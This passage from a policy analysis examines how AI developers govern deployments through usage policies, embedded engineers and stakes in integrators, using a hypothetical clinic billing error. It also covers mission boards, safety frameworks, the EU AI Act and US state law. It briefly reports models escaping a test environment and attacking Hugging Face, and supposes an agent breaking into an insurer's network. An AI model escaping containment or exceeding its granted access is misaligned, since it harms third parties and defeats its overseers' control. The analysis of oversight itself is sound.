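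A developer can rewrite these rules for all its customers at once without needing a stake in any of them. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the company's high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see and exempted dealings between businesses. The current version, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to November 12, 2026, also covers decisions that a business makes about a person, such as an employer's ranking of job applicants. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) required human review only for automated "high-stakes decisions", but eight days after Anthropic's change, OpenAI added actions, transactions and submissions.

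Usage rules are harder to enforce than to write. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access", and all of these except the warning withhold some or all service. OpenAI's standard services agreement, in its May 2025 version, lets it suspend a customer when the law requires it, when the customer breaks the agreement or OpenAI's policies, in a security emergency, or over unpaid fees, but it does not list poor results as a reason. OpenAI's usage policies go further and reserve the right to withhold access where OpenAI reasonably believes this is necessary to protect anyone.

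A developer can also cut off a customer by mistake. In April 2026 a company with more than 60 Claude accounts lost all of them at once and complained that it could appeal only by filling out a Google form. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic later restored the accounts and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system.

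A contract can give a developer more precise powers than an ownership stake can. Until October 2022, OpenAI made customers wait for its approval before they launched an application. In November it also stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI probably gave up its say over individual deployments because nobody can review the plans of a million business customers one by one.

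### Embedded engineers

Embedded engineers have almost no formal authority over a customer, but they make many of the important decisions. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an advertisement for a job in London, puts the engineer in charge of scoping the work and designing, building and rolling out the system. The customer's leaders help choose which tasks to automate, but they are much less likely to discuss how reliable an answer must be before it can be sent without review, who gets an alert when something fails, or whether the system can be paused for one clinic without stopping the rest. Whoever writes the code usually decides these details.

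If the customer overrules them, the engineers can only refuse to build or maintain the system. But they see far more than anyone else from the developer, because they work with the customer's data and tools and hear the complaints. In its advertisement, OpenAI asks them to pass on what they learn about the models to its research and product teams, and says it measures their success partly by "production adoption", meaning that the customer actually uses the system. That target gives engineers a reason to fix problems quickly, but it also discourages them from recommending a pause.

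The defence agreement places OpenAI engineers with security clearances inside the department. According to ExecutiveGov, part of their role is to help ensure the department follows the agreed safeguards. A developer can therefore use embedded engineers to check how its model is used, again without owning a stake.

A developer can even direct engineers it doesn't employ. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) bind outside firms that work for OpenAI or on its behalf. A firm must name its staff 15 days before a project starts, and those staff need OpenAI's approval to do similar work for another AI lab at the same time. The firm must report a security incident to OpenAI within 24 hours, and it may not tell the customer or a regulator about the incident unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. OpenAI can demand the firm's logs and inspect its records for up to a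 year after the contract ends. The firm still needs the customer's written approval to move data out of the customer's systems. These terms cover security, not the quality of the model's work, but a developer that can write them could also write one about billing errors.

### Ownership rights

A majority owner can use the directors it picks to replace an integrator's managers or instruct them on matters that no contract mentions. For example, it could require a person to check every medical code for the first three months of any new project. A minority owner can argue for the same policy but may lose the vote. A negotiated veto would let it block decisions but not force them.

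An owner with a board seat sees budgets, plans, and reports on which customers are unhappy. Owning shares doesn't entitle it to read patients' records, because the records belong to the clinics and privacy law protects them. The integrator must follow the owner's orders within the limits of company law, but the integrator's customers don't have to.

### Should the clinics pause the model?

The differences between these routes are clearest when something goes wrong. Medical coders translate doctors' notes into standard codes for diagnoses and treatments, which insurers use to decide what to pay. The work is repetitive and expensive, so it's an obvious job for a model. Pennic (2026) reports in *Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude Across Healthcare Claims* that Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, is introducing Claude into its claims and revenue work.

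Suppose a network of clinics handles 10,000 visits a week and uses a model to assign billing codes. The system sends bills straight to the insurer when it rates the code as reliable, and passes the rest to a human coder. The clinics change the layout of their notes, and the model begins to code 3% of visits one level too high, adding $40 to each of those bills. The result is 300 wrong bills and $12,000 in overcharges a week. The network can let the system run and correct the bills later, have people check every code, or switch the model off. If it has let most of its coders go, switching the model off will leave thousands of visits unbilled.

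The usage policies don't settle the matter. Anthropic exempts business operations that "do not advise or decide about a specific individual" from its high-risk requirements. Medical coding may well qualify, although every bill concerns a specific patient. OpenAI's rule covers submissions that materially affect a person's interests, so automatic billing might need human review if its errors affect patients seriously enough. Both developers also ban fraud, which could apply if the network knew about the overcharging and let it continue. An honest mistake in the first week probably breaks neither company's rules.

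Here are four possible relationships between the developer and the clinics. In the last two, the developer owns part of the integrator but none of the clinics.

| Arrangement | Can the developer order the clinics to pause? | Can it order the integrator to suspend its service? | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's-length contract, independent integrator | No | No | Yes, on the contract's grounds |
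| 10% of the clinic network, with embedded engineers | No | There is no integrator | Yes, on the contract's grounds |
| 20% of an integrator run as a standalone joint venture | No | Only with other owners' support | Yes, on the contract's grounds |
| 70% of an integrator | No | Yes | Yes, on the contract's grounds |

The developer cannot order the clinics to pause in any of these cases, because only the network's managers and whoever owns the network can do that.

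With an arm's-length contract, the developer may never hear about the coding errors. The notes and codes pass through its systems, but under the 2025 agreement OpenAI may use customers' content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, unless the customer agrees to more. The customer alone is responsible for judging whether the output is accurate. So the clinics or their integrator will probably discover the errors when an insurer complains. If they tell the developer, it can offer advice or improve the model. It could also withdraw the model, but that would be out of proportion to one badly coded visit in 33, because the clinics would lose the model for every other job they use it for.

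The minority stake in the network resembles OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings. Here the developer's engineers built the system and work beside the coders, so they might notice the errors within days. They could also change a setting so that a person checks every code, but that doesn't mean they have the right to. If the managers want the system left alone, an owner with 10% of the votes can't overrule them. But managers who understand the system less well than the engineers do would probably take their advice, so most of the developer's influence in this case comes from its engineers and very little from its shares.

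In the joint venture, which resembles Ode, the developer's staff work alongside the integrator's engineers, so the developer probably learns of the errors too. The developer needs the support of its co-owners to make the integrator suspend its service. One of them may be the private equity firm that owns the clinics, which can press the integrator as a shareholder and instruct the clinics as their owner. PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026) reports that private equity firms have begun placing AI experts in the companies they own, and these experts would help them use that power. The private equity firm may have more control over the deployment than anyone else involved, including the developer.

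If the developer owns 70% of the integrator, as at the OpenAI Deployment Company, it can have the integrator's managers make a person responsible for every billing code again. It can do this for every customer with the same system, including clinics that haven't yet noticed any errors. The clinics can object that their contract doesn't allow it, or hire another integrator to turn the automatic billing back on. They might not realise that the developer made the decision.

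### Does ownership add anything to a contract?

The argument that it does runs as follows.

1. A supply contract gives the developer only the powers written into it, and most of these are powers to refuse.
2. A majority owner can direct an integrator on matters that nobody foresaw when they wrote the contract.
3. The integrator settles much of how its customers use the model, including the model's permissions and the human checks on it.
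4. By owning the integrator, then, a developer gains control over deployment that its supply contract doesn't give it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise holds only in some deals. OpenAI's rules for outside firms include many orders, so a developer can use a contract to require things as well as to refuse them. A stake lets a developer direct an integrator only if it carries a majority of the votes or equivalent rights, so Anthropic's reported share of Ode does not qualify unless its contract grants such rights. How much the integrator decides depends on the customer. A large bank with its own engineers will set its own permissions and checks, whereas a small network of clinics may accept whatever the integrator provides. The argument is therefore strongest when the developer owns a majority of the integrator and the integrator's customers have few engineers.

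A contract may not fully replace a majority stake, because a developer can write a clause about billing errors only if it thinks of them in advance. Deployments fail in ways that nobody predicted, and a majority owner can respond to a new kind of failure without renegotiating with the integrator.

A sceptic can reply that a stake in the integrator adds little, because a developer doesn't need a vote when it already controls access to the model, its strongest source of influence. A developer that can cut off a customer can also threaten to do so, which lets it use its power to refuse service almost as a power to give orders. Most clinics would take seriously a warning that they must have a person check the codes or lose Claude.

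This is right about how much damage a developer can do this way, but the threat works only if the customer has no alternative. Anthropic had doubted that the contracts it saw would uphold its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it reached no deal with the defence department, which got its models from OpenAI instead. Anthropic could keep Claude out of work it objected to, but couldn't stop the department from using another developer's AI for it. A clinic network with a competent integrator could likewise move its coding to a rival model, perhaps within weeks. A developer that carried out such threats over ordinary mistakes would also soon lose customers.

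Withdrawing the model is also too drastic a response to the clinics' problem. When one bill in 33 is wrong, the sensible response is probably to keep the model and have people check its work for a while. Whoever runs the system can arrange that in an hour, but an outside developer wouldn't know that it was necessary.

Even where a stake gives the developer no new power, it can change what the developer wants. Suppose the clinics pay $5,000 a week for the model while the system runs, and the integrator makes a profit of $10,000 a week. A four-week pause costs a developer without a stake $20,000. With 20% of the integrator it loses $28,000, and with 70% it loses $48,000. A larger stake also increases, in the same proportion, what the developer loses if the clinics get fed up and cancel. If the contract has another two years to run, pausing is worthwhile for any size of stake whenever it reduces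 the chance of cancellation by more than about 4 percentage points (4 weeks out of 104). In this simple case, a bigger stake makes the developer care more about the decision but doesn't favor either choice.

That changes if the integrator gets paid for results. Suppose a pause would forfeit a $50,000 bonus for automating enough of the coding by the end of the quarter. The developer's threshold stays at about 4 points without a stake, but rises to about 5 with a 20% stake and nearly 7 with a 70% stake, so a bigger owner needs a stronger reason to stop. A bonus for accurate bills could have the opposite effect. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* suggests that pay for results may become more common, and the choice of result to reward could matter as much as the size of the stake. These calculations leave out the patients who overpaid, who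 have no contract to cancel and whose losses affect the developer's decision only if somebody complains.

A stake can also influence which model a customer gets. Fractional AI ended an 11-month partnership with OpenAI when the Anthropic venture bought it, according to TNW's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation* (2026). Eddie Siegel, one of Fractional AI's founders, compares choosing a model to choosing a programming language, which matters but doesn't decide whether a project succeeds. The choice matters more for control over deployment, because a developer can withdraw access or enforce a usage policy only after a customer adopts its model.

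Owners also usually know more, but this is the advantage of ownership that a contract can most easily match. The clinics' errors come to light because engineers sit next to the coders, and OpenAI already sends engineers to customers in which it has no stake. A developer could get most of what a stake offers by placing engineers in the clinics, writing a right to demand human checks into the contract, and tying part of its fee to results. It would still lack authority over an integrator when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. For that, it needs a majority of the votes or equivalent rights.

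## Whether the developer's own boards and safety rules cover the firms it owns

OpenAI can order the Deployment Company to have people check every medical code again, but someone at OpenAI has to decide to do so. In an ordinary company, that would be a manager, who answers to directors, who answer to shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body meant to hold the company to its mission when the mission conflicts with profit. Both developers designed these bodies before they entered the services business. Anthropic's trust dates from 2023, and OpenAI agreed to its present arrangement in October 2025, five weeks before it announced its stake in Thrive Holdings.

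### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Such a company can make profits for shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and set conditions for not opposing it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists them in detail.

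Under the memorandum, the Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. The Foundation's safety and security committee can demand safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not a member of the corporation's board but may attend its meetings.

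How far these powers apply to a business OpenAI owns depends on a few phrases. The committee oversees how "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates" handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models. The memorandum doesn't define a controlled affiliate, but US securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, a contract or some other means. By that definition, the Deployment Company is a controlled affiliate, but Thrive Holdings probably isn't. A joint venture in which OpenAI held a fifth of the votes wouldn't be one either, unless a contract gave OpenAI more power than its shares did.

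The committee's right of approval is narrower. It covers "PBC actions relating to safety and security", meaning actions by OpenAI's own corporation. The committee could stop OpenAI from giving the Deployment Company an unreleased model, or object to how OpenAI votes its shares there, but it can't directly veto a decision by the Deployment Company's managers. If OpenAI lets a bad practice at the Deployment Company continue, there may be no action to approve or reject, so the committee would have to rely on its power to demand safeguards.

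The directors' duties have a similar limit. The directors of OpenAI's corporation must consider only the mission, not shareholders' gains, when deciding "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". "Enterprise" probably includes subsidiaries, but the rule doesn't bind the directors of the Deployment Company, who have outside investors to consider.

The California Attorney General also secured a list of decisions that need the Foundation's written approval, including rewriting the mission and selling material assets of the corporation and its subsidiaries. The list doesn't include buying or founding a business, and it exempts one class of voting shares when OpenAI issues them to pay for an acquisition. State officials have no more say over acquisitions than the Foundation does. California gets 21 days' notice of a change in who controls OpenAI, and Delaware gets advance notice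 of significant changes in corporate governance under the conditions in its Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Buying a consultancy such as Tomoro would normally require neither notice.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides power among five classes of shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public.

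| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
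| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who are insulated from any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but the trustees manage this one for a purpose, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Their main power is to choose directors. In 2023 they also had a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. Anthropic's reported $300 million investment in Ode might not have required notice, since it is less than a quarter of 1% of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand when it filed.

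The founders' single share lets them win any general vote and elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that when most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and that the share lapses once fewer than three founders have been left for 90 days.

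Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership gives him some support. One of its five seats is empty. Of the four current trustees, one runs a global health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one used to chair the Federal Reserve and one teaches physics at Harvard.

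None of these classes of shares carries a vote at Ode. The Trust picks most of Anthropic's directors, the directors supervise its managers, and the managers cast perhaps a fifth of the votes at Ode. The Trust could replace directors who ignored a dangerous deployment, but that would take time and wouldn't by itself stop the deployment.

Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. They must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. They can therefore weigh the cost of a safety measure, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do. But the duty expressly includes affected people, and a patient who receives a wrong bill could be one of them if Anthropic is partly at fault.

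### What the safety frameworks attach to

A safety framework is a developer's published procedure for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to "any new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't already address. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance what AI can do (even if only OpenAI uses them), and significant changes to how an existing model is available, such as letting customers train it further on their own data. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides.

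These rules apply to models and the systems built on them, and don't mention subsidiaries, affiliates or joint ventures. If the Deployment Company builds a much more capable agent for a bank, the framework could apply because of what the agent can do, but OpenAI's ownership of the company would make no difference.

OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with frontier AI laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI published it on May 28, the month it announced the Deployment Company. The framework applies to "covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally". It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. Like the older framework, it has no rule for affiliates or joint ventures.

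Ownership could matter more than the wording of the two frameworks suggests, because both treat internal and external use differently. The Deployment Company's engineers are supposed to build for what OpenAI's models will soon be able to do, so they may want to try a model before its release. Pre-release use by an independent integrator would plainly be external, but OpenAI could treat the Deployment Company's use as either internal use by its own group or external use by a separate business. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with high cyber capabilities needs safeguards against malicious users before external deployment, whereas large-scale internal deployment calls for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving.

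Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework began from the same idea as OpenAI's, that a model's abilities should determine its safeguards. These rules protect independent customers as well as businesses the developer owns, but they cover only the developer's own models. Ode prefers Claude but uses rivals' models where Claude falls short. When Ode installs a rival's model, Anthropic's policy does not cover it, even though Anthropic owns part of Ode.

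The frameworks also deal with disasters, and most failed deployments do far less harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The clinics in the earlier example overcharged by $12,000 a week. If 2,000 similar networks ran the same faulty system, they would overcharge by $24 million a week and pass $1 billion after about 42 weeks. Even then, the error wouldn't fit any of the legal framework's four categories, which are cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

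Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version was still in force in September, according to *Update* (2026) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. That version predates the current split between the Foundation and the corporation, and all of OpenAI's deals with deployers described above.

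### A subsidiary and a joint venture

Two failures, the billing error and a security breach, show where the gaps are. In the breach, an integrator gives an agent wide access to the clinics' network so it can repair broken links between record systems, and the agent uses a security flaw to get into an insurer's computers.

Such a break-in is now plausible. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible.

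| Failure | Subsidiary in which OpenAI holds 70% | Joint venture in which Anthropic holds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong billing codes | OpenAI can order a fix. The Foundation's committee has a role only if this counts as "safety and security". | Anthropic needs its co-owners' support to order a fix. The Trust has no direct role. |
| Break-in by an agent | The committee can review what happened and demand safeguards. OpenAI can suspend the service. | Anthropic can withdraw Claude under its usage policy. The Trust can only replace Anthropic's directors. |

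On paper, the rules cover the subsidiary well in the case of the break-in. The subsidiary is a controlled affiliate, an agent attacking another company is a security problem under any interpretation, and OpenAI has enough votes to carry out whatever the committee demands. OpenAI has the same votes in the case of the billing error, so its managers can fix it if they want to, but no mission body clearly has the job of making them do so.

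In either case, Anthropic's most reliable power over the joint venture is to withhold the model, as it could from any customer. If OpenAI held the 20% stake instead, its committee could still approve or reject OpenAI's own decisions, including whether to keep supplying the model. But the committee would probably lose the right to review practices inside the venture, because the venture would no longer be a controlled affiliate. The size of the stake and any contractual rights therefore affect a mission body's powers more than the scope of a safety framework, which is the same for both ventures.

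### How well the overseers have done so far

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said OpenAI had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging, but found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has its own staff. It also couldn't establish whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes that led up to the Hugging Face attack.

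A lack of staff would matter even more for the Deployment Company. A few directors can review the handful of major models OpenAI releases in a year, but not every installation in thousands of businesses. They would have to approve general rules and rely on the company's reports about whether its engineers follow them.

The boards also overlap. The *OpenAI Report Card*, in which campaigners grade OpenAI on the memorandum's first year, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the corporation's. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who isn't on the corporation's board. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

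The overlap between the two boards should do less harm on safety than on other subjects, because on safety the directors must put the mission first in both roles. It also means most of the Foundation's directors already know what the corporation is doing. But when the Foundation reviews a decision to expand the Deployment Company, nine of its 11 directors will be reviewing a business they also govern as directors of the corporation.

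Some directors also have ties to deployers. The *OpenAI Report Card* points out that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run businesses that OpenAI's website profiles as customers. Their experience could help them spot a bad deployment, but they could also be slow to support a rule that would burden their own companies.

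*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Alphabet (Google's parent, an ordinary for-profit corporation) to see whether their different structures lead to different conduct. Lévesque concludes that all three follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She says that training frontier models costs so much that every developer depends on investors, whatever its charter says.

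"Any" is too strong, because OpenAI's committee did delay two models, and OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached a critical level of cyber capability. Both presumably cost it money. Anthropic can also answer that its trustees have no financial interest to favour. But Lévesque's explanation applies especially to service ventures, because private equity firms don't invest in an integrator to advance a developer's mission. The press and the board also pay attention to a delayed model launch, but not to a delayed billing project at a network of clinics.

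### Whether oversight follows ownership

A developer's oversight arguably extends to the firms it owns, first because it covers the models they use. If OpenAI has tested whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, that model is as safe or unsafe when a subsidiary uses it as when anyone else does, so the subsidiary benefits from the test without needing its own rule. A parent company can also make a subsidiary follow its policies. Banks routinely do this with compliance rules, and OpenAI has the votes to do it at the Deployment Company.

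This is a good argument about dangerous abilities in the models themselves. It's weaker on permissions, human checks and the decision to switch a system off, because the integrator and its customer settle these after the model has passed its tests. Also, being able to impose a policy on a subsidiary doesn't oblige the developer to do so. The argument hardly applies to a joint venture, where the developer has to persuade partners who never adopted its mission.

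The opposing argument is based on those partners. Directors generally owe duties to their own company and all its shareholders, so a director of the Deployment Company who gave up revenue purely for OpenAI's mission might have to justify that to TPG or Bain Capital. But OpenAI has reportedly given these investors a guarantee, so it would bear most of the cost of a pause, and the financial pressure against caution would come from its own finances.

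The meaning of "safety and security" therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider what a pause would cost only if the problem at the Deployment Company falls outside those words. OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation, as Not For Private Gain complains, and it has a reason to interpret the words narrowly because it has promised investors a high return. The Foundation has a financial interest too, since its stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion and pays for its grants.

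Ode's co-owners reportedly have no guarantee. If Anthropic owned 20% of the integrator in the earlier example, a four-week pause at the clinics would cost the other owners $32,000 in profit, which would give them a reason to object. But a private equity firm that also owned the clinics might want the pause more than Anthropic did, because it would have to deal with the insurers the clinics had overcharged.

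On balance, the developer's oversight extends to a firm it part-owns only where the developer has control and its safety rules already cover the danger. The partners could supply much of the missing oversight by contract. The Deployment Company's charter could give the Foundation's committee the same right of approval it has over OpenAI, and the owners of a joint venture could agree that any one of them may suspend a system it considers unsafe. Neither venture has published its voting rules, so the partners may already have agreed to such terms. These terms are much easier to get before the investors put in their money than during a dispute about pausing a system.

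## Who is legally responsible when developer and deployer share an owner

The owners of an integrator can agree on strict safety terms, but a patient who receives a wrong bill isn't a party to that agreement and usually can't enforce it. Patients, insurers and regulators have to rely on the law, which treats the developer, the integrator and the clinic as separate companies even when they share an owner. Regulation gives each company duties according to what it does in the supply chain. A shared owner could matter more in liability law, which decides who pays after something has gone wrong, because people who have lost money look for a defendant who can afford to repay them.

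### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority" for professional purposes. A provider that supplies the EU must comply even if it has no office there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

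A supply chain can contain two providers. Suppose an integrator uses Claude to build a system that ranks job applicants, and sells it under its own name to a bank in Frankfurt. Anthropic is the provider of the model, the integrator is the provider of the system, and the bank is the deployer.

The integrator's duties under the EU AI Act don't depend on whether Anthropic owns part of it. A company that builds a model into a system is a downstream provider under the Act, "regardless of whether the AI model is provided by themselves and vertically integrated" or comes from another company under contract. The integrator therefore can't leave its duties to an owner that has already tested the model.

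Ranking job applicants is one of the Act's high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties.

| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, provider of the model | Document the model and tell integrators what they need to know to build on it. For the most capable models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. |
| Integrator, provider of the high-risk system | Manage risks, test accuracy and security, design the system so that people can oversee it, certify it before sale, and correct faults. |
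| Bank, deployer | Follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs, inform workers and applicants, and stop using it if it becomes dangerous. |

Only the first row is in force. The European Parliament and Council postponed the rest in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The duties for high-risk uses such as employment, education and credit assessment now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2028 as the new date for other high-risk systems, including AI built into products such as medical devices. Neither medical billing nor tax return preparation is on the high-risk list, so most of these duties probably wouldn't apply to the systems in the clinics and in Thrive's accounting firms even if they operated in Europe.

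### When a customer becomes a provider

A company can become a provider without meaning to. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or any other company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank job applicants has changed the system's purpose in this way. The bank is then both provider and deployer, which the Act allows, according to Shoosmiths' *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain*.

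The company that first supplied the system is no longer its provider, but it must still help the new one. Since the July amendments, it must hand over enough technical documentation for the new provider to check its compliance, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It would be odd for a supplier to claim that exemption while its own engineers were helping the bank make the change.

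Under the Act, a company that has someone else develop a system can be its provider. A European bank that commissions a hiring system and runs it under its own name may therefore be the provider, even if it has no engineers who could certify it. Most of Ode's customers reportedly own the software Ode builds for them. In Europe, owners of high-risk software could be responsible for certifying it, while the integrator that understood the system would only be a supplier. The Act would still require the two to agree in writing on information, technical access and help.

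Retraining a model rarely shifts responsibility in the same way. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the threshold for creating a new model as a third of the computing power used to train the original. If OpenAI trained a model with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, an accounting firm would need about 2 × 10²⁶ more to become the provider of its own version. Retraining on a few million corrected tax returns would use far less, so OpenAI would remain the only model provider.

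Ownership may affect who supervises an AI system. The original Act let the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervise a system directly when the same provider developed both the system and its model. The July amendments expand the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's update. OpenAI and the Deployment Company are separate legal persons, so it's unclear whether they would be "the same provider" under the original wording. If they aren't, a national authority might supervise the system while the Commission supervised the model.

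### American laws on frontier developers

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. California and New York have laws about the most powerful models, but these mostly address catastrophes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

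SB 53 defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The law uses affiliates only to measure the developer's size. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a developer with $300 million would qualify if it controlled an integrator with $250 million. The integrator would have no duties under SB 53 because it hasn't trained a frontier model.

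Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* says "affiliates" may include major investors, but this can be true only of investors with control. Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic wouldn't by themselves make Amazon an affiliate. Anthropic's reported minority stake in Ode wouldn't make Ode an affiliate unless a contract gave Anthropic control.

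The more important gap is in SB 53's definition of "deploy", which is to make a model available to "a third party". The law doesn't say whether an affiliate is one. Suppose OpenAI lets the Deployment Company use an unreleased model in a customer project. If the Deployment Company is a third party, OpenAI has to publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the time that use begins. If the use is internal, OpenAI sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The better reading seems to be that OpenAI has to publish, because the Deployment Company is a separate legal person with outside investors and the customer is plainly a third party. OpenAI's safety framework doesn't answer this question either.

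New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), it uses California's definitions of an affiliate and of deployment, so it has the same gap. It is stricter on incident reporting and penalties. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that developers get 72 hours to report an incident and that repeat violations can cost $3 million. The same analysis confirms that companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models aren't frontier developers.

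New York will require large developers to name certain beneficial owners in a disclosure statement. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires them to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model changes hands. DWT's list of the statement's contents doesn't include the businesses that the developer owns, although a customer of an integrator would want that information.

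Governor Kathy Hochul came close to making ownership matter for incident reports. Her memorandum on signing the original bill, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allowed a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge if an "unaffiliated third party" had modified the model. This allowance presumably would not have covered a modification by the developer's own subsidiary. The rule that sets the 72-hour deadline in Senate Bill 8828 doesn't draw this distinction. A later proposal, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10373* (2026), would exclude a large developer's affiliates from the third parties that could verify its compliance.

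None of this would help the overcharged patients, because a billing error is not a catastrophe. A draft federal law, the SAFE AI Act, might help them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says it would also include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections.

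An agent that breaks into an insurer's computers while repairing a clinic's records fits that description of liability well. It is less clear whether a wrong billing code does. The model did something nobody intended and the insurer lost money, but a court might call this a faulty product rather than an action against anyone. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues expect most of its measures to start only 18 months after it passes. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that a separate proposal by Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

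### When a parent company has to pay

Until Congress passes such a law, injured people depend on ordinary liability law, where limited liability restricts whom they can collect from. Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but they don't have to pay its debts. This lets people invest in businesses they don't run, but it also lets a corporate group put a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets.

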